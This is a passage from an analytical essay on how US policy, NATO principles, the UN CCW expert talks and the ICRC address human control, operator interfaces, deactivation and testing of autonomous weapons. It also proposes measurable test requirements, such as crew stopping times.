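The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack, so a battery that fires by itself can comply. Other duties are more concrete:

- Testers have to try the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
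- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, including which actions they have to take and which the system will take.
- The interface must give "transparent feedback on system status".
- Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources.

Some of these duties would have helped in past shootdowns. According to Hawley, the director who readied the launchers before an American F/A-18 was shot down in 2003 didn't expect them to fire. If so, a display that made clear what the batteries would do by themselves might have saved the aircraft.

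The duty to report system status is easier to meet without helping operators, since a designer could argue that a single green light counts as feedback. The directive doesn't specify which faults a display must report, so even one that didn't show an IFF failure like the Gettysburg's might comply.

The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fired would have no such failures. But the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

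### Who checks the design?

The heads of the military departments, the special operations commander and the directors of defence agencies must build weapons that meet these requirements. They must also certify that operators have had training in what the system can do and how to use it.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that the interface is easy to understand, that the training is adequate and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Speed was a problem with the Patriot, whose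 corrected software reached Dhahran a day late.

However, a new system like Patriot or Aegis would probably not need this senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or mass attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. It also exempts weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use. The exemption for defensive weapons has a practical purpose, since armed forces need them quickly. But all four shootdowns examined earlier involved air-defence systems, so senior officials would not check the kind of interface with the worst documented record. Exempt weapons must still meet the design duties, which ordinary procurement officials and testers have to enforce.

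The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them, but the design duties still apply. A weapon covered by a waiver must still have an understandable interface, but three senior officials no longer have to confirm that it does. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers, which lets legislators ask questions but doesn't replace the officials' check.

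The directive requires a new review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. It also calls for testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Retraining a learned classifier every few weeks fits that aim, but the directive doesn't specify how much retraining counts as a substantial change. Smaller changes still need testing to confirm that critical safety features work as well as before.

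NATO's principles for responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are less specific. They call for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, contain almost the same rule on deactivation. But NATO's principles cover all military AI, and they don't specify what a weapon's operator must be able to see or which official must approve the weapon.

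### A revision that is overdue

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Written after the dispute with Anthropic, it also requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

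The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". The definition has no time limit, so a battery would arguably count as controllable even if the crew monitoring it could shut it down only after it had destroyed an airliner.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary a week later, warning that a hurried revision could weaken testing and human judgement and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also warned that if an American weapon killed civilians in a host country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such deaths. Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether allies knew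 about autonomous weapons on their territory, but none about what operators would see or how long they would have to intervene.

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or made changes without publishing them. It was also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want the command to begin operating by October 2027 and plan to discuss purchasing powers for it with Congress. The 2023 directive makes the services and agencies responsible for designing weapons, and most combatant commands responsible only for using them. If the new command starts buying drones, a revision would need to make it responsible for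 their interfaces and testing too.

The Pentagon had already approved a new edition of its doctrine on how American forces choose targets in April 2026, without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, one chapter describes a future shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply those guidelines.

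A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice, so the statement is consistent with the chapter's account of a possible future. But the proposed change would give operators the monitoring role in which people most easily lose awareness. Any revision of the directive that allowed this change would need stricter rules on displays and stopping times than the 2023 version has.

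### Do legal reviews look at the operator's screen?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. Weapons that need senior approval must have one review before development and another before fielding.

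An Article 36 reviewer could have good reason to examine interfaces and operators, though the article mentions neither. The law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets, and with some weapons that depends on whether a crew can read the display correctly. A missile could be accurate enough to pass a review and still be unlawful to use near an air route if crews regularly mistook airliners for bombers. A government could answer that better training would solve the problem, but that is harder to accept if nobody has tested trained crews.

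States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the lawyers saw any evidence about operators. The American directive lists the legal review and the interface check separately, and it doesn't require the lawyers to consider operator test results. They could easily do so. According to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report summarised by the UN disarmament office, UNODA, governments carry out legal reviews during procurement, when they also specify how people will interact with a weapon.

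### What the UN experts agreed

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be binding.

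The UN text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. In a United Nations transcript from the last hours of the talks, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. By that test, a drone classed as semi-autonomous under American policy would fall under the UN description if it could also choose its own targets, even if its owner never used that ability.

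An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains many specific measures. States should:

- limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
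- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself, or both;
- test it in realistic simulations, and train commanders and operators in its abilities and limits;
- provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

The deactivation measure has a large gap because it accepts a self-destruct mechanism as an alternative. A drone with no radio link could comply if a timer eventually blew it up, even though nobody could call off an attack that began before then. The draft also affirms that people and states remain responsible because they cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. It requires a responsible human chain of command and an internal system for investigating incidents.

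The experts changed the text considerably before adopting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States".

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
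| Law | International law, in particular the laws of war | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Design | Designers and developers must take the rules into account | References to design and development removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not named as requirements | Removed, after a July 2026 draft had included them |
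| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must" conduct them, by Türkiye's account |

In den Bosch described the rest of the adopted text to delegates a week later, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it contained measures to exercise control, reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and ensure accountability. He said it also required that people be able to understand how a weapon is used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. He did not give the exact terms on training, interfaces or deactivation.

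With the references to design and development removed, an official who wants a clearer display can no longer cite a sentence in the agreed text that explicitly applies the rules to designers. States can still regulate what engineers do, and measures that apply throughout a weapon's life must include its design.

### Why the order of three words mattered

Delegates spent much of the final week arguing over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgment". In the first version, "human" applies to both nouns, but in the second it might apply only to "judgment", so a machine could supply the control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the debate.

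Israel objected that the original phrase suggested continuous human supervision. It argued that people can also exercise judgement by designing the system, planning the mission and setting limits beforehand. The United Kingdom thought that human control was only one of several controls an armed force might need. Norway replied that an instrument should protect the human role because technology lets armed forces hand over more and more tasks to machines. Pakistan noted that people choose the area, duration and target profile, and that the new wording could be read as letting a machine control itself.

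Ireland proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgement for as long as a weapon is operating. Singapore gave air defence as a counterexample, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could meaningfully intervene. Norway answered that the proposal didn't require constant control. If the law requires someone to reassess an attack because circumstances have changed, that person needs some way to make the weapon respond.

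Pakistan made the most important point for design, which is that a diligent commander satisfies a rule requiring only care, whatever the weapon can do, but a rule requiring the ability to act means someone has to build that ability into the weapon. Singapore is right that a veto is useless against some missiles, but that objection doesn't apply to drones that search for hours, so a rule could reasonably require a working means of recalling them.

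Each government can interpret the adopted wording in its own way. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control.

### Two more years of talks

The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Early on 21 November, after an all-night session, the states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews.

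States that oppose binding rules mostly argue that existing law is enough. Russia told delegates in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise control. It also expects the weapons to reduce harm in war. Israel considers the current laws of war sufficient, while Türkiye wants to protect research, industry and confidential source code. The United States proposed writing non-binding guidelines over five years.

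States on the other side think the weapons are spreading faster than diplomacy. Austria argued in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way and weaken it. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 CCW members. Campaigners also want limits before the weapons become established. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists unlawful killings, biased algorithms and lost accountability among the dangers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that armed groups and criminals could acquire the weapons.

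Press accounts disagree about whether France and Germany favored binding rules. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, citing the *Guardian*, lists them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

The argument that existing law is enough is fairly strong for the basic rules on targeting. Much of the December draft applies those rules to autonomous weapons, and almost everyone agrees that they apply. The argument is weaker for design, because the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and require feasible precautions but don't specify what a screen must show, how quickly a crew must be able to stop an attack or when a retrained classifier needs a new test. Governments could agree on such details without a treaty, though each could drop them under pressure.

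### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty that would add to existing law. After the conference, it said that states had missed an opportunity. It asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot adequately predict, and to restrict all others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that autonomous weapons that target people would endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

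The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it stops being one when they get off, and a weapon programmed to attack such buses may not detect the change. Tanks don't change status in this way, so the weapon has less to assess.

This restriction is clear enough for a designer to follow because it limits the targets the software may look for. But it would do little to prevent the failures in automated air defence. Missiles are military by nature, so the rule would permit a battery to attack them, and the battery could still mistake an airliner for one. The rule would not protect friendly jets either, since they are also military objects. It covers targets whose status changes, so preventing misidentification would require a separate rule on testing.

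Although the ICRC calls for prohibitions, its delegate told the experts that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. The ICRC regards limits on targets, duration and area as a minimum, while Israel and Canada regarded them as measures to choose from according to the situation. The ICRC and Norway also asked the group to restore a limit on the number of attacks, which an engineer can enforce exactly. Norway called this limit a practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions.

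### Which requirements could an engineer test?

An engineer needs a measurable result and a pass mark. Most of the official wording lacks a pass mark, and some of it also lacks a measurable result.

| Requirement | What an engineer could measure | What someone else must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a set area, time and number of attacks | Whether the weapon ever exceeds them in trials, including after it loses its link | The limits for each mission |
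| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Whether any parameter changes without a logged human command | Which changes are significant |
| Timely deactivation | Seconds from the first sign of a mistake until the weapon stops | How many seconds are acceptable |
| Feedback on system status | How many deliberately introduced faults crews notice, and how fast | Which faults matter |
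| Understandable interface | How often trained operators correctly predict what the weapon will do next | The required score |
| Less automation bias | How often crews reject wrong labels | The required score, since "as far as possible" sets none |
| Appropriate human judgement | Nothing until someone says which decisions belong to people | Which decisions, with what information and how much time |

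Limits on area, time and number of attacks are the easiest to test because the weapon either exceeds them or doesn't. The rule on mission parameters is nearly as easy to test. Israel proposed changing it to forbid only modifications that would violate the laws of war. That would allow harmless updates, but each update would then need a legal judgment instead of a check that an engineer can automate.

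"Timely" becomes testable once someone supplies a number. Suppose a buyer requires at least 95 percent of trained crews to stop a mistaken attack within 20 seconds, and 59 crews chosen at random all succeed. If the true success rate were only 95 percent, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8 percent,

so the buyer can be about 95 percent confident that the design meets the requirement. If the buyer wants to allow one failure, the test needs 93 crews. That is affordable for a major weapon, but the crews must not know when a mistake is coming, and repeating the test with one well-rehearsed crew would prove much less.

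"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is the vaguest of the requirements and the most important one in American policy. Its defenders can fairly say that no single level would suit both a missile battery and a drone that searches for hours, and the vagueness helps governments agree. But it also means that a manufacturer can't clearly fail the requirement, and that an operator blamed for a shootdown can't easily show that the design left too little room for judgment.

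The Pentagon could keep the flexible phrase but require officials to specify, for each weapon, which decisions people make, what information they have and how many seconds they have to decide. Testers could then mix mislabelled tracks into realistic attacks. If crews fired on 95 percent of the tracks that the software correctly labelled hostile and on 90 percent of those it mislabelled, then however the policy described their role, their judgement would be changing very few outcomes.

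The UN group could ask for the same record instead of trying to agree on one time limit for every weapon. For an air-defence system like the one in Singapore's example, the record would show that the crew has no time to veto. The state would then have to justify the weapon by its limits on area, duration and targets, and by its rate of misidentification.
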